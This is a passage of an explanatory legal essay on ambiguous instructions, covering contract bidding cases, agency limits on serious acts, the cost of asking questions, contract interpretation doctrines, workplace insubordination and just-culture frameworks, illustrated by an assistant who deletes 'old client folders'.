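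That happened to S.O.G., a contractor whose job included diverting a river. The contract had a diagram of the government's diversion plan, labelled "schematic and for the purpose of estimating only". S.O.G. took this to mean it could choose its own method, and proposed a very different plan that would have taken the water outside the river's banks. The government insisted on the plan in the diagram, which S.O.G. said cost it an extra $2 million. The U.S. Court of Claims rejected the claim in 1976. Judge Davis wrote that the court did not have to agree with either side's interpretation, because S.O.G. had not had a patent ambiguity resolved before bidding.

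Metric Constructors, by contrast, won against NASA in 1999, in a case that the U.S. Department of Justice cites for its definition of a patent ambiguity. Metric's contract for a building at the Kennedy Space Center called for new lamps shortly before completion. NASA thought Metric had to replace every lamp, including working ones it had used during construction. Metric thought it had to replace only broken or burned-out lamps, and there was evidence that others in the trade read such clauses the same way. A federal appeals court found Metric's interpretation reasonable and the ambiguity latent, so it read the clause against NASA, which had drafted it.

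According to LexBlog, a contractor in Metric's position must also show that it relied on its interpretation when preparing its offer. This requirement makes it harder to invent a convenient reading after the dispute begins.

A recent example is the Federal Circuit's *Korte Construction Co. v. Secretary of the Army* (2026). Korte won a contract worth about $72.8 million for work that included a hangar at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma. Under the specification, Korte was to "extend the base wide chilled water" piping to the edge of the hangar, but the base had no such system. Korte concluded that it did not have to install any chilled water pipes, and the Army disagreed. When the Army later decided it didn't want the pipes, it removed them from the contract and took back $493,639.43.

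Korte lost, mainly because the court found that the only reasonable reading of the specification and drawings required the pipes. The court added that if any ambiguity remained, Korte should have asked about it. Ignoring an express requirement because it seems impossible to carry out is a typical sign of a patent ambiguity. Korte later told the Army that the requirement was "obviously the product of a scrivener's mistake" and that it had recognized this while pricing its bid. Its subcontractor called the provision "unbiddable". Korte replied that it had never seen an ambiguity and had read the contract as not requiring the pipes. The court saw no real difference, since that reading gave the specification's words no effect. The decision is not a binding precedent, and the duty to ask was a second ground for it, as in Singapore.

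The same rule applies to much smaller contracts. PubKGroup's *Failure to Clarify a Patent Ambiguity Before Accepting Contract Dooms Contractor's Claim* describes a dispute between the Social Security Administration and Harry Chupnick, a contractor who represented himself. The dispute was over whether a hearing in which a judge speaks briefly but swears nobody in counts as "not held as scheduled" or as begun but not completed. The board called this a patent ambiguity and decided for the government because Chupnick had not asked about it before he accepted the contract. That seems harsh, since the two categories look distinct until one thinks of a hearing that opens and closes almost at once, and many people would not think of that when signing.

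The rule exists partly because a question before bidding costs far less than a lawsuit afterwards. It also prevents a bidder who notices a mistake from keeping quiet, pricing the job on the cheaper interpretation and claiming extra money later. The drawback is that whoever wrote the confusing document escapes the consequences. In S.O.G.'s case, the government did not have to show that its own interpretation was correct.

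Agents have a stronger reason than bidders to speak up, because they owe the principal loyalty, but bidders usually have weeks to study the documents and a set procedure for questions, while an agent may have a few minutes. The ambiguity in the manager's message about "old client folders" would probably not count as glaring, since most people would settle on one meaning without noticing the other. But suppose the assistant lists the folders from before 2020 and sees that forty belong to clients who were in touch this month. He then has good reason to doubt his interpretation and should ask before deleting anything, even though he had no reason to ask when the message arrived.

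### Acts that need clearer words

Some acts are so serious that an agent should not infer permission for them from general words. Under comment h to § 2.02 of the *Restatement of Agency (Third)*, when an act would have serious consequences for the principal, the agent has to consider whether the principal would have meant to authorise it. A broad instruction may not be enough to show that.

The Kentucky Supreme Court's *Ping v. Beverly Enterprises, Inc.* (2012) concerned a broad power of attorney, a document appointing someone to act for the signer. Alma Duncan signed it in 1998 in favour of her daughter, Donna Ping. It let Ping perform "any, all, and every act and thing whatsoever" that was requisite and necessary, and it required her powers to be interpreted liberally. Eight years later Duncan had a stroke, and Ping moved her to a nursing home, where Ping signed a stack of admission papers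 without reading them. One was an optional agreement to send any dispute to arbitration, which would have taken away Duncan's right to go to court.

After Duncan died, Ping sued the home for negligence, and the home relied on the arbitration agreement. The court held that Ping had no authority to sign it. The power of attorney dealt mainly with Duncan's property, money and medical care, and its general words covered only what was needed for those purposes. The Kentucky Supreme Court considered similar facts in *Kindred Nursing Centers Limited Partnership v. Wellner* (2017) and repeated the statement in *Ping* that authority to give up access to the courts "is not to be inferred lightly".

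Arbitration is an awkward example, because federal law does not let states treat arbitration agreements worse than other contracts. In 2017 the US Supreme Court struck down a stricter Kentucky rule that required explicit words for arbitration in particular. Courts also disagree about what authority a request to deal with a nursing home implies. In a New Mexico case, a resident had authorised her granddaughter to complete her admission paperwork, and Judge Sutin held that under the circumstances this let the granddaughter agree to arbitration. That request at least covered those particular papers, whereas Duncan had signed a general document eight years before anyone considered a nursing home.

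Legislatures have made clearer rules for some acts. Section 201 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute for US states, lists things that an agent may do only if the power of attorney expressly says so. They include:

- making a gift
- creating, changing or ending a trust that takes effect during the principal's lifetime
- changing who will receive money or property when the principal dies
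- passing the agent's own authority on to someone else
- giving up the principal's right to a survivor's benefit under a pension

A document that allows the agent to do everything the principal could do does not cover these acts. Utah has enacted the section, and the Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2026) uses almost the same words to require an express grant. The model act's drafters explained that such acts put the principal's property and estate plans at risk.

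The list doesn't depend only on how much a transaction is worth. Under the model act, an agent with general authority over real property can sell the principal's house, but needs express permission to give away something worth much less. The principal receives money for a house sold at a fair price but gets nothing in return for a gift.

No comparable statute covers an office assistant's deletion of files, but the same distinction is useful there. Moving a folder to an archive resembles the sale, because the firm still has what it needs in another form, while destroying the only copy is closer to the gift. "Clear out" is an ordinary way to ask for archiving, but a cautious assistant would want a more explicit instruction before destroying the only copy.

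### Weighing the cost of a question

Simple arithmetic shows why it matters so much whether a deletion is reversible. What follows is an illustration with invented figures and not a legal test. Call the chance that the agent has misread the instruction *p*, the loss that would remain after any repair *L*, and the cost of asking *c*. The loss includes the cost of the repair itself. The agent should ask when

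*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the accounting assistant thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the manager means departed clients. Asking would take a few minutes of both people's time and slightly delay the job, at a total cost of $15.

If the server keeps deleted folders for thirty days, restoring the forty active clients' folders would take perhaps two hours and cost $100. With a 10 per cent chance of a mistake, the expected loss from going ahead is $10. A question would cost $15, so he can reasonably delete the folders and tell the manager what he has done. Asking would be worthwhile only if he put the chance of a mistake above 15 per cent.

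If the server keeps no copies, the same mistake costs $50,000, as in the original example. The expected loss is then $5,000, more than three hundred times the cost of asking. Even if he were 99.9 per cent sure of his reading, the expected loss would be $50, so he should still ask. On these figures, asking is worthwhile unless the chance of a mistake is below 3 in 10,000.

The estimate of *p* is the weak part of the calculation, because an assistant who never notices the second meaning will set *p* to zero and see no reason to ask. The legal rules therefore depend on what a reasonable reader would have noticed, as well as on the doubts the agent actually had.

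Asking too many questions also makes the answers much less useful. A manager who gets forty questions a day will start approving them without reading them. Courts have similarly worried about requiring banks to inquire too often. In cases about suspected fraud by a customer's own representative, which the UK Supreme Court reviewed in *Philipp*, one judge warned against obligations that needlessly hamper banking. Another, mindful of the vast number of cheques people present every day, expected that a bank would only rarely have to stop and inquire.

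Reducing the possible loss is often cheaper than asking. If the assistant can copy the folders to another disk for $5 before deleting them, a mistake will cost about $100 to repair and he no longer needs to ask. He can also begin with departed clients' folders from before 2020, which the manager wanted deleted under either interpretation.

If the principal cannot be reached, the agent has to compare the expected loss from acting with the cost of waiting. Suppose the manager is travelling until Saturday and nobody else at the firm knows what she meant. If waiting means renting extra storage for $500, the assistant should wait, because acting carries an expected loss of $5,000. But if the server will fill up on Thursday night and stop the firm from filing its clients' tax returns, at a cost of $20,000, he should first delete the folders that both readings cover, then act on the more likely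 reading if that doesn't free enough space. Goff's condition that there must be time to ask allows for this kind of emergency.

The principal may also receive the question and not answer. What the agent can infer from the silence depends on what the agent wrote. If the assistant asked, "Do you mean old folders or former clients?", he can't tell from the manager's silence which she meant. If he wrote, "I'll delete everything from before 2020 at noon on Thursday unless you object", her silence is some evidence that she agrees, but she may not have seen the message.

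Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that she reads it in time, and a 90 per cent chance that she objects if she reads it and sees a mistake. If the assistant's reading is wrong, he will hear nothing 37 per cent of the time. Suppose also that she never replies when she agrees. Her silence would reduce the chance that he is wrong from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent. With no backup, the expected loss from deleting the folders would still be nearly $2,000, so he should telephone her before noon on Thursday. If she does not pick up and nothing urgent depends on the disputed folders, he should leave them alone.

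## How contract law treats words with two meanings

The accounting manager and her assistant both work for the firm and are supposed to want the same result, but a buyer and a seller usually want different things. When a buyer and a seller read the same words differently, a court usually first tries to establish whether one reading is better, and many cases end there. Otherwise, the court has three main options. It can hold that the parties never agreed on the point. It can hold both to what one party meant, because the other knew or should have known of that meaning. Or it can read the words against whoever wrote them.

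### Two ships named Peerless

The best-known case of failed agreement is *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, which the English Court of Exchequer decided in 1864. The buyers had agreed to take 125 bales of cotton "to arrive ex 'Peerless' from Bombay". Two ships named *Peerless* sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The seller offered cotton from the December ship. The buyers refused it because they had meant the October ship, and the seller sued.

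The seller's lawyer argued that it made no difference which ship carried the cotton. He said the contract named the ship only so that the deal would end if the vessel was lost. Chief Baron Pollock compared this to selling goods in one warehouse and delivering similar goods from another. The buyers' lawyer, Mellish, argued that the ambiguity was latent, since nobody could see it until they learned there were two ships. He said the court could therefore hear evidence about which ship each side had meant, and if they had meant different ones, there was no contract. The judges stopped him there and decided for the buyers without giving reasons.

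The rule that made the case famous comes from a lawyer's argument. The seller argued that the buyers' defence would fail even if it was true, so the court assumed it was true, and nobody had to prove which ship the seller had in mind. The judges may only have thought that the buyers did not have to accept cotton from a ship they had not agreed to. But the rule caught on, and the American Law Institute included it in § 20 of its *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. Under that section, the parties have not agreed if they attach materially different meanings to their words and neither knows, or has reason to know, what the other means.

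This solution works best when the parties discover the misunderstanding early. The seller in *Raffles* still had his cotton and could sell it to someone else, though perhaps for less. The solution would be little help to the accounting firm, whose folders are already gone.

### What each side knew

Often one side is better placed to notice the misunderstanding. Section 201 of the same Restatement, which Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reprints, covers that situation. If the seller had known that the buyers meant the October ship, and the buyers had not known that he meant another, the contract would have been for the October cotton. The same would be true if he merely should have known what they meant, as long as they had no reason to know what he meant. If each side should have known what the other meant, neither meaning prevails.

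Under § 201, a party who knows that the other means something different is more at fault than one who fails to notice. A seller who knows what the buyers mean and keeps quiet is held to their meaning, even if the buyers could have discovered the second ship by checking a newspaper.

In *Joyner v. Adams*, a 1987 decision of the North Carolina Court of Appeals, $93,695.75 depended on which of two meanings a lease amendment had. Marguerite Joyner leased land for an office park to a developer, J. R. Adams. Under the 1975 amendment, Adams paid a fixed rent, but unless he had all the land divided into lots ready for individual leases by 30 September 1980, he would owe the rent increases he had avoided. On that date, one lot had water, sewer lines and roads but no building. Joyner had understood the amendment to mean that Adams must at least be ready to start every building, while Adams had understood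 that he only had to make the lots ready for building.

The trial judge found that Joyner and Adams had never agreed on this point, but awarded her the money because Adams had drafted the amendment. The appeals court sent the case back because the judge had not decided whether either knew, or should have known, what the other meant. Joyner had testified that she told Adams she wanted a more specific provision about buildings. Her testimony suggests he knew what she wanted, but it may also suggest she knew the existing words did not guarantee it. To win, she needed a finding that Adams knew or should have known her meaning and that she had no reason to know his.

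### What is chicken?

In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp.* (1960), Judge Friendly had to decide what "chicken" meant. A Swiss company had ordered frozen chicken from a New York seller under two contracts. The first was for 75,000 pounds of birds weighing 2½ to 3 pounds each, at 33 cents a pound, and 25,000 pounds of smaller birds at 36½ cents. When the first shipment reached Switzerland, the buyer found that the larger birds were old stewing chickens. It had wanted young chickens for broiling and frying, and sued on the grounds that the goods did not match their description.

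Dictionaries supported both meanings, so the buyer turned to the wording of the contract, which called for chickens in two sizes. The smaller birds had to be young, because old chickens do not come that small, and the buyer argued that the larger ones must therefore be young too. Judge Friendly was not convinced, writing that a seller could properly fill an order for apples in two sizes with two different kinds.

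The buyer also relied on its cables, which were mostly in German but used the English word "chicken". The buyer said it chose the English word because the German *Huhn* covers both young and stewing birds. But Ernest Bauer, the seller's secretary, testified that he had asked a Mr Stovicek, who was acting for the buyer in New York, what kind of chickens the buyer wanted, and Stovicek had answered "any kind of chickens". Bauer said he then asked in German whether the cable meant *Huhn*, and Stovicek said yes.

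Finally, the buyer called three witnesses to show that people in the poultry trade used "chicken" for young birds. But one wrote "broiler" in his own orders when he wanted a young bird. Another worked for the company that had supplied the stewing chickens, and when the seller inquired about "chickens", he had asked which kind it wanted. Because the seller had only just entered the trade, the buyer also had to show that the seller actually knew of the usage, or that it was so well established that anyone could be presumed to know it.

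One of the seller's own witnesses testified that "Chicken is everything except a goose, a duck, and a turkey." The seller also pointed out that the contract referred to government grading, and the Department of Agriculture's regulations listed stewing chickens as a class of chicken. Its best argument was probably price. Young birds of the larger size cost 35 to 37 cents a pound, and the buyer was paying 33. Friendly thought the buyer could not have expected the seller to take a deliberate loss.

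Friendly ruled against the buyer because, as the plaintiff, it had to prove that the contract used "chicken" in the narrower sense, and it had not done so. The buyer may well have wanted young birds all along, and Friendly did not find otherwise. The seller's own understanding counted only because it matched a dictionary meaning, the regulations, some trade usage, the market price and what Stovicek had told Bauer.

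The burden of proof therefore settled a case in which both sides had a plausible reading. If the seller had been suing for an unpaid price, it might have had to prove that it delivered what the contract required, and the same evidence might not have been enough. Bauer's question to Stovicek also mattered, because the buyer's argument about German and English would have been much stronger without it.

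### The reading that makes business sense

Courts also consider the result each reading would produce. In the UK Supreme Court case *Rainy Sky SA v Kookmin Bank* (2011), six buyers had ordered ships from a Korean builder, payable in instalments. Kookmin Bank had issued bonds promising refunds in certain circumstances. The buyers had paid $46.62 million by the time the builder got into financial trouble.

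The third paragraph of each bond mentioned the instalments due before delivery and then promised to pay the buyer "all such sums due to you under the contract". The buyers thought "such sums" meant those instalments, so the bank would have to refund them whatever the reason. The bank thought it meant sums due in the cases listed in the second paragraph, which included cancellation of the contract and loss of the ship but did not mention the builder's insolvency.

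The buyers' reading gave the second paragraph no obvious purpose, but the bank's made the bond useless in the situation where a buyer would most want it. Lord Clarke held that when a term has two possible meanings, a court should generally choose the one more consistent with business common sense, and the buyers won.

Lord Justice Patten, in the court below, had favoured the bank. He thought a court should depart from the most natural meaning only if that meaning led to an extreme result. He reasoned that judges do not know what pressures shaped a deal, and that the builder might have been unable to get insolvency cover. His caution is fair, since a party may have accepted a term that looks foolish in court in return for something else. Lord Clarke answered that the bank's lawyers would have given a credible reason for leaving out insolvency if they could have thought of one.

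A court cannot use business sense to override clear words. Lord Clarke discussed a 1995 decision about several leases with rent-review clauses, where the landlords wanted a result that the judges thought commercially improbable. The landlords won under the one lease whose words clearly required that result. Under two others, the more obvious reading favoured the landlords, but one judge accepted that the words could have another meaning and adopted it.

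A court applying this approach to "old client folders" would probably decide that the phrase meant the folders of departed clients, because an accounting firm has little reason to destroy records it still uses. That would settle the meaning, but the assistant might still have been reasonable in reading the phrase differently.

### Reading against the drafter

If the evidence does not settle which meaning applies, a court may choose the one less favorable to the party who supplied the words. Lawyers call this rule *contra proferentem*, and it appears in § 206 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*.

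One reason for the rule is that the drafter could have been clearer. The court in *Joyner* added that a drafter is more likely to have looked after its own interests and to have had reason to know where the text is uncertain, and may even have left it unclear on purpose. The other reason is to protect the weaker party, since someone buying insurance or accepting a website's terms of service usually cannot change the wording.

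These reasons support different versions of the rule. *Flipping the Script* (Horton, 2009) describes how courts from ancient Rome to Victorian England used it only as a tie-breaker, when every other guide to meaning had failed. American courts then developed a stricter version for insurance policies, under which an insurer could lose even if its reading was the better one. In an 1877 fire insurance case, the US Supreme Court accepted that the insurer's reading was "most consistent with the literal import of the terms" but ruled against the insurer because the clause was ambiguous. Courts later extended the strict version to other standard forms, though many have since gone back to using the rule as a tie-breaker.

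Horton doubts that the strict version helps consumers by making contracts clearer, since most people never read the small print. He defends it by arguing that a standard form should mean the same thing for everyone who signs it, and that companies can profit from ambiguity. His example is a group of lawsuits over Ford trucks. Buyers said that Ford had promised an "upgraded radiator" 1.42 inches thick and installed the standard 1.02-inch one. Ford's representative testified that the phrase was ambiguous. This testimony was useful to Ford, even though Ford had written the document, because if the words were ambiguous, each buyer might need to give evidence about what they had understood. That would make it difficult to bring the claims together in a class action.

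The rule is much weaker between equals. In *Joyner*, the appeals court held that the trial judge should not have used it, because both sides knew the property business, had negotiated for some time, and had looked closely at the disputed provision. The court also wanted evidence that one side had chosen the words, not just typed them. The rule would have been hard to apply in *Frigaliment*, because the seller wrote the confirmation but the buyer's cable had already used the word "chicken". Judge Friendly did not rely on the rule there, and in a 1964 case he wrote that judges should read a contract between two businesses "with icy neutrality".

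The rule also doesn't always favour the poorer party. Horton found one court that used it in favour of a Coca-Cola bottling company, and another that used it against an employee who had drafted his own employment contract. A reader can also lose the rule's protection by staying silent, as bidders for US government contracts do when they don't ask about an obvious ambiguity.

### Instructions and agreements

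Courts have sometimes read instructions against the person who gave them. In an 1806 case that Horton describes, a Spanish firm told an American merchant to ship tobacco to Europe and to "seek captains of fidelity, American born". The merchant used foreign ships, which were captured. He argued that the court should read the instructions against the firm because 3,000 miles separated them. Chief Justice Marshall agreed, and held that the firm had told him only to use neutral ships.

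The English dispute between Credit Agricole and Muslim Commercial Bank concerned two documents missing from the list in a letter of credit. Here too, the Court of Appeal's decision had much the same effect as reading the credit against the bank that had issued it, Muslim Commercial Bank. *Unclear or Ambiguous Instructions in the World of Documentary Credits* explains that the banking rules governing the credit required instructions to be "complete and precise" and to state exactly which documents would trigger payment. The rules did not specify what would happen if a bank ignored this.

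This contract rule looks much like the agency rule in *Ireland v Livingston*, since both put the risk of ambiguity on whoever chose the words. But the two bodies of law remain separate, mainly because an agent owes different duties to a principal than one contracting party owes to another.

The commentary to the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* accepts that the parties to a business deal often have conflicting interests. The New York seller knew when it signed that it would supply stewing chickens, because young birds would have cost more than the buyer was paying. It was entitled to do so as long as stewing chickens met the description. If the Swiss company had instead hired Bauer as its agent to buy chickens in New York, and he knew that its customers expected to fry them, he would not have been entitled to buy old birds for a better margin, whatever the regulations said.

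Loyalty makes an agent's position stricter than a seller's, but an agent needs only a reasonable reading of its instructions, as the Wyoming lender's loan broker had. A contract has to have one meaning for both sides, so a party with a sensible reading still loses if the court prefers the other one. In *Rainy Sky*, the bank had to pay even though its reading was arguable and had persuaded two appeal judges. The same words could therefore make a contractor liable but not an agent.

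Contract law's concern for weaker parties also doesn't fit neatly into agency law. A customer who instructs a bank is usually much weaker than the bank, but as the principal, the customer bears the risk of a reasonable misreading. If the ambiguity comes from the bank's own printed form, however, there is a good case for reading the form against the bank, even though the customer filled it in and signed it.

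Finally, the manager did not need the assistant's agreement for her message to have effect. He already had a duty to follow her instructions, so he had to do something about the message, even if that was only to ask what she meant. A court therefore cannot hold that the message had no effect because she and the assistant meant different things, as it might for the sale of cotton in *Raffles*.

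## How workplaces separate honest mistakes from misconduct

Even if a court decided that the accounting manager's message had two reasonable meanings, the firm would still have to decide whether to discipline the assistant. In a unionised workplace, an employee can usually challenge that decision before a labour arbitrator, a neutral outsider who settles disputes under the agreement between employer and union. The most serious charge likely to result from a misread instruction is insubordination, which means deliberately refusing a superior's order.

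### A clear order that the employee understood

Arbitrators treat insubordination severely. *Insubordination*, a law-review note on American arbitration awards of the 1940s, explains that production cannot wait while people argue about an order, so an employee who objects should obey first and file a grievance afterwards. Employees may refuse orders to do something illegal or unusually dangerous. Refusing any other order risks dismissal, even if the order breached the union agreement.

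Such a strict rule would be unfair to people who did not know what their superior wanted. The employer must therefore prove that there was an order and that the employee understood it as one. A foreman who asks whether someone would like to do a job has not given an order. Employees who understand an order but think it is improper are treated less leniently. One employee honestly but wrongly believed that an order violated earlier arbitration awards, and the arbitrator accepted this only as a reason for a lighter penalty.

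To prove that an employee disobeyed an order, an employer in the Canadian federal public service has to show that a person in authority gave a clear order, that the employee understood it, and that the employee did not comply. Rootham (2024), in *Martens v. Deputy Head (Department of National Defence)*, applied that test to two emails. On 9 January 2019 Randall Martens, a defence scientist, received an assessment that recommended freezing his pay. His section head asked him to read it and sign to confirm that he had read it, but gave no deadline. Martens arranged to discuss it with a director general on 22 January. In the meantime the section head asked him whether he would be signing, which made the instruction sound less firm. Rootham found that Martens had not disobeyed a clear order up to that point.

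On 23 January the section head told Martens to read and sign the assessment before doing anything else that day. Martens did neither. Rootham upheld a one-day suspension, although the refusal had done the employer "at most, trifling harm". An independent reviewer had found that the department should not have prepared the assessment yet, because the period of work it covered was one month too short. This finding did not excuse his refusal, since by then Martens knew exactly what his superior wanted.

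*Worker Was Not Insubordinate*, in Canadian HR Reporter, describes a 2010 award that set aside a worker's discipline entirely because a note was unclear. A Canada Post carrier with 35 years' experience had packages for a house where cones blocked the driveway, so she left a card in the community mailbox. Her supervisor later went to the house, followed tyre tracks through a field, and learned that the residents were using them as a temporary driveway. The supervisor left the carrier a note saying that more packages were coming and that she should use the other driveway. The next day the carrier saw the tracks, decided not to risk her own vehicle on them, and left cards again. Canada Post suspended her for a day.

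Canada Post argued that she had received a clear written order and should have obeyed it and complained later. The arbitrator, James Dorsey, found that a note about "another driveway" was not a clear order to drive off the road, down an incline and across a field, and that such an unusual route needed more explanation. The carrier had not handled the matter perfectly, since she barely looked up from her work when the supervisor asked why she had not delivered the packages. But she had reported her concerns to a superintendent that same day, which people defying an order do not usually do.

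Dorsey's reasoning resembles agency law's approach to serious acts, where an agent should not infer permission from general words. An employer that expects something surprising has to say so plainly before it can punish anyone for not doing it.

Because instructions must be clear, an employee can disobey one and then claim to have misunderstood it. In an example from the USW, a North American union, a supervisor tells a worker to "stop smoking", and the worker then smokes in another part of the plant. The supervisor might have meant only the first place, or the worker might be making excuses, so an arbitrator has to decide what the worker actually understood.

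Sometimes a record shows what the worker understood. Canadian HR Reporter's *Deficient performance not insubordination* describes an inspector who did not report that a contractor had ignored a manager's new instructions about where to install clean-outs (access points for clearing a drain). The union argued that the manager should share the responsibility because he had not put the change in writing. The arbitrator rejected this because the inspector's own diary showed that he knew where the clean-outs were supposed to go. The inspector was at fault for poor performance, but not for insubordination.

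Asking what an order means is not a refusal to carry it out, and employees can't be expected to fulfil a duty to ask if they can be dismissed for it. According to The Citizen's *Insubordination at work*, a South African employer dismissed an employee named Ndlovu for gross insubordination, but the commissioner who heard the case found that Ndlovu had only asked the chief executive to clarify an instruction.

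### Notice and just cause

Many union agreements allow discipline only for "just cause" but don't define the term. Daugherty (1966), in *Appendix to Arbitrator Daugherty's decision in Enterprise Wire Company*, condensed the practice of American arbitrators into seven questions, now known as the seven tests. If the answer to any of them was no, the employer normally lacked just cause.

Daugherty's first question was whether the company had warned the employee of the likely disciplinary consequences of the conduct. The company must have communicated its rules and penalties, orally or in writing. He made an exception for offences so serious that any employee should expect punishment, such as theft, drunkenness at work and insubordination. The remaining questions were whether the rule or order was reasonably related to the business, whether the company investigated before deciding, investigated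 fairly, found substantial evidence and treated employees alike, and whether the penalty suited the offence and the employee's record.

Warning employees of the consequences is separate from giving them a clear order. An accounting firm could warn its staff every month that insubordination leads to dismissal and still give them unclear instructions. The firm also could not use Daugherty's exception against an assistant who had merely misread a message, because misreading a message is not insubordination. It would need some other rule, perhaps one against deleting client records without keeping a copy, and would have to show that it had told him about that rule.

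The requirement to investigate matters at least as much when an instruction was ambiguous. Daugherty wanted the employer to look into any possible justification before deciding on a punishment, because people become less willing to change their positions afterwards. Under this rule, the manager would first ask the assistant what he thought "old" meant, and check whether the folders and the messages they had exchanged supported his answer.

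TCU (2006), a transport union, describes the award as the universally recognised classic on just cause, while Labor Notes, a publication for union activists, calls the seven tests contradictory and not widely accepted. Most arbitrators now use the tests as guidelines without insisting on all seven, according to the Montana Department of Labor & Industry's *Just Cause*.

### A justified dismissal without misconduct

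An employer may have good reason to dismiss someone who has not committed misconduct. The difference matters in unemployment insurance, because Wisconsin and other US states withhold benefits from people dismissed for misconduct.

Walter Neubeck drove a taxi in Wisconsin for eight weeks in 1939 and had three minor accidents. He also once handed in only 25 cents of a 40-cent fare, which he said was an oversight. The company dismissed him and opposed his claim for benefits. It argued that dismissal for negligence is dismissal for misconduct, because a negligent driver violates the standards of care that everyone has to observe.

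In *Boynton Cab Co. v. Neubeck*, Fritz (1941) rejected that argument, writing for the state's supreme court. He limited misconduct to wilful or wanton disregard of the employer's interests and to carelessness so serious or so frequent that it shows equal culpability. Isolated ordinary negligence did not count, and neither did "good-faith errors in judgment or discretion". Fritz reasoned that the legislature had wanted to cushion the effects of unemployment, particularly for less capable workers on low incomes, and that a broad definition would have denied benefits to many of the people most likely to need them. Because "misconduct" was ambiguous and losing benefits was a penalty, he chose the narrower meaning.

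The company could still dismiss Neubeck. In *Fitzgerald v. Globe Union*, where a worker used the wrong stamp and 6,000 items became scrap, the court likewise held that breaking a work rule may well justify dismissal without amounting to misconduct. Wisconsin has since added a lesser ground for refusing benefits, called "substantial fault", but the law firm Axley's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Interprets "Substantial Fault"* notes that it does not cover inadvertent errors.

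An assistant who honestly misread "old client folders" would therefore have a good claim to benefits in Wisconsin, even if the firm no longer trusted him with its server. A large loss might weaken that claim. Fritz quoted the British umpire for unemployment benefit appeals on an employee who had stuck 500 wrong labels on tins. The umpire allowed the employee's claim because a single mistake is generally not misconduct, but he made an exception for cases where the direct consequences are fairly obvious to the employee and likely to cause serious loss.

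The exception requires the harm to be obvious. If the assistant thought he was removing files nobody wanted, the harm wasn't obvious, even though he was permanently deleting client records. The exception would fit him better if he had seen this month's correspondence in the folders and deleted the folders anyway.

### Reason's decision tree

Another reason airlines and hospitals go easy on honest mistakes is that they want staff to report them. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the University of Manchester psychologist James Reason (1997) argued that organisations need reports of errors and near misses to prevent accidents, and that people will not supply them if they expect punishment. He still favoured sanctions for a small proportion of unsafe acts, such as sabotage or reckless rule-breaking, because the workforce would not take seriously a system that ignored such acts. He used the term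 "just culture" for a workplace where people trust the organisation enough to report but know where the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour lies.

British Airways told its flight crews that it would consider discipline over a reported incident only if someone had taken a risk that "no reasonably prudent employee" with the same training and experience would have taken. Reason notes that the rate of reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while the number of reports that the airline assigned to its two highest risk categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. The policy may explain only part of these trends, because there was no comparison group and the airline was making other safety changes at the time, including a confidential questionnaire for pilots.

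Reason also devised a decision tree for judging individual unsafe acts. Vietnam Airlines, in its own guide to just culture, presents it in five stages. With the branches Reason gave them, they work as follows:

1. The investigator considers whether the person intended both the action and its harmful consequences. If so, the case may be a crime, and the organisation should hand it over to the authorities.
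2. If the person did not intend the harm, the investigator checks for alcohol or drugs. Someone who took medication for a genuine condition is less culpable than someone who took drugs for fun, though not blameless.
3. The investigator then asks whether the person knowingly broke a safety procedure. If the procedure was workable and correct, the violation may be reckless. If it was unworkable, or if everyone routinely ignored it, the organisation has helped to cause the violation.
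4. If the person broke no rule knowingly, the investigator applies the substitution test. Would another person, equally motivated, competent and qualified, have done the same thing in the same circumstances? If not, the error may be negligent, unless poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains it.
5. A person who passes the substitution test has made a blameless error. The investigator still looks for a history of similar errors, which would suggest a need for training or counselling.

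The accounting assistant meant to delete the forty folders but did not mean to destroy records the firm needed. He was sober, and no procedure told him to do anything differently, so the result depends on the substitution test. If the firm shows the manager's message and the list of folders to three colleagues who do similar work, and two of them also sort by date, the assistant passes. If he has also never made a similar mistake, the tree classifies the deletion as a blameless error, and the firm should look at how it words its instructions and why its server allows permanent deletion.

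The case changes if the firm requires staff to copy client folders to an archive before deleting them, and the assistant knew this but skipped the copy to save time. His reading of "old" is as reasonable as before, but the analysis never reaches the substitution test because he knowingly broke a procedure. This may be a reckless violation if the archive works, but much of the responsibility shifts to the firm if the archive has been full since March and the whole office has stopped using it.

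Suppose instead that there is no such rule, but the list on his screen showed that clients had sent documents to all forty folders that week. His three colleagues say they would have stopped and asked the manager, so he fails the substitution test. If he has worked at the firm for three years, he was probably negligent. If he is a temporary worker on his first morning and nobody has explained the filing system, the fault lies largely with whoever gave him the job.

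The tree gives sensible results for these variants, but the substitution test can make bad habits look blameless if everyone shares them, because it compares a person with their colleagues. If nobody in the office ever opens a folder before deleting it, all three colleagues will honestly say that they would have done what the assistant did.

### Human error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped to bring just culture into American hospitals, divides conduct into human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour. Human error is inadvertent, like a slip or a lapse. At-risk behaviour, which includes shared bad habits, is a choice that increases risk, made by someone who does not recognise the risk or wrongly believes it is justified. Reckless behaviour means much the same as recklessness in the *Model Penal Code*.

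Marx recommends consoling people who make errors, coaching those who engage in at-risk behaviour, and disciplining the reckless. He also recommends that the organisation look at what encouraged the behaviour. An assistant who clicks on the wrong folder has made a human error. If he always deletes folders without looking inside, because it is faster and nothing has ever gone wrong, that is at-risk behaviour. The manager should explain the danger and stop praising him for speed. An assistant who notices both meanings of "old" and deletes anyway is reckless here too.

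An honest misreading does not fit neatly into one category. The assistant meant to delete those folders, but if he never noticed that "old" had two meanings, he did not knowingly take a risk. Most people would probably call that a human error. If he had a vague doubt and dismissed it, at-risk behaviour is a better description.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

The people who sort conduct into these categories nearly always know what happened next. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that knowing the outcome affects how people judge a decision, even when it should make no difference. In one of their scenarios, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition that causes chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and lengthen his life, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. Students rated the decision more highly if they read that the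 operation had succeeded than if they read that the patient had died.

Baron and Hershey found similar effects, which they called outcome bias, across five studies that included other medical decisions and gambles for money. The students judging the physician had all the relevant information that the physician had, so the patient's death was not evidence about the quality of the decision. In other cases it can be reasonable to learn from an outcome, because a bad result may be a sign that the person who made the decision overlooked something.

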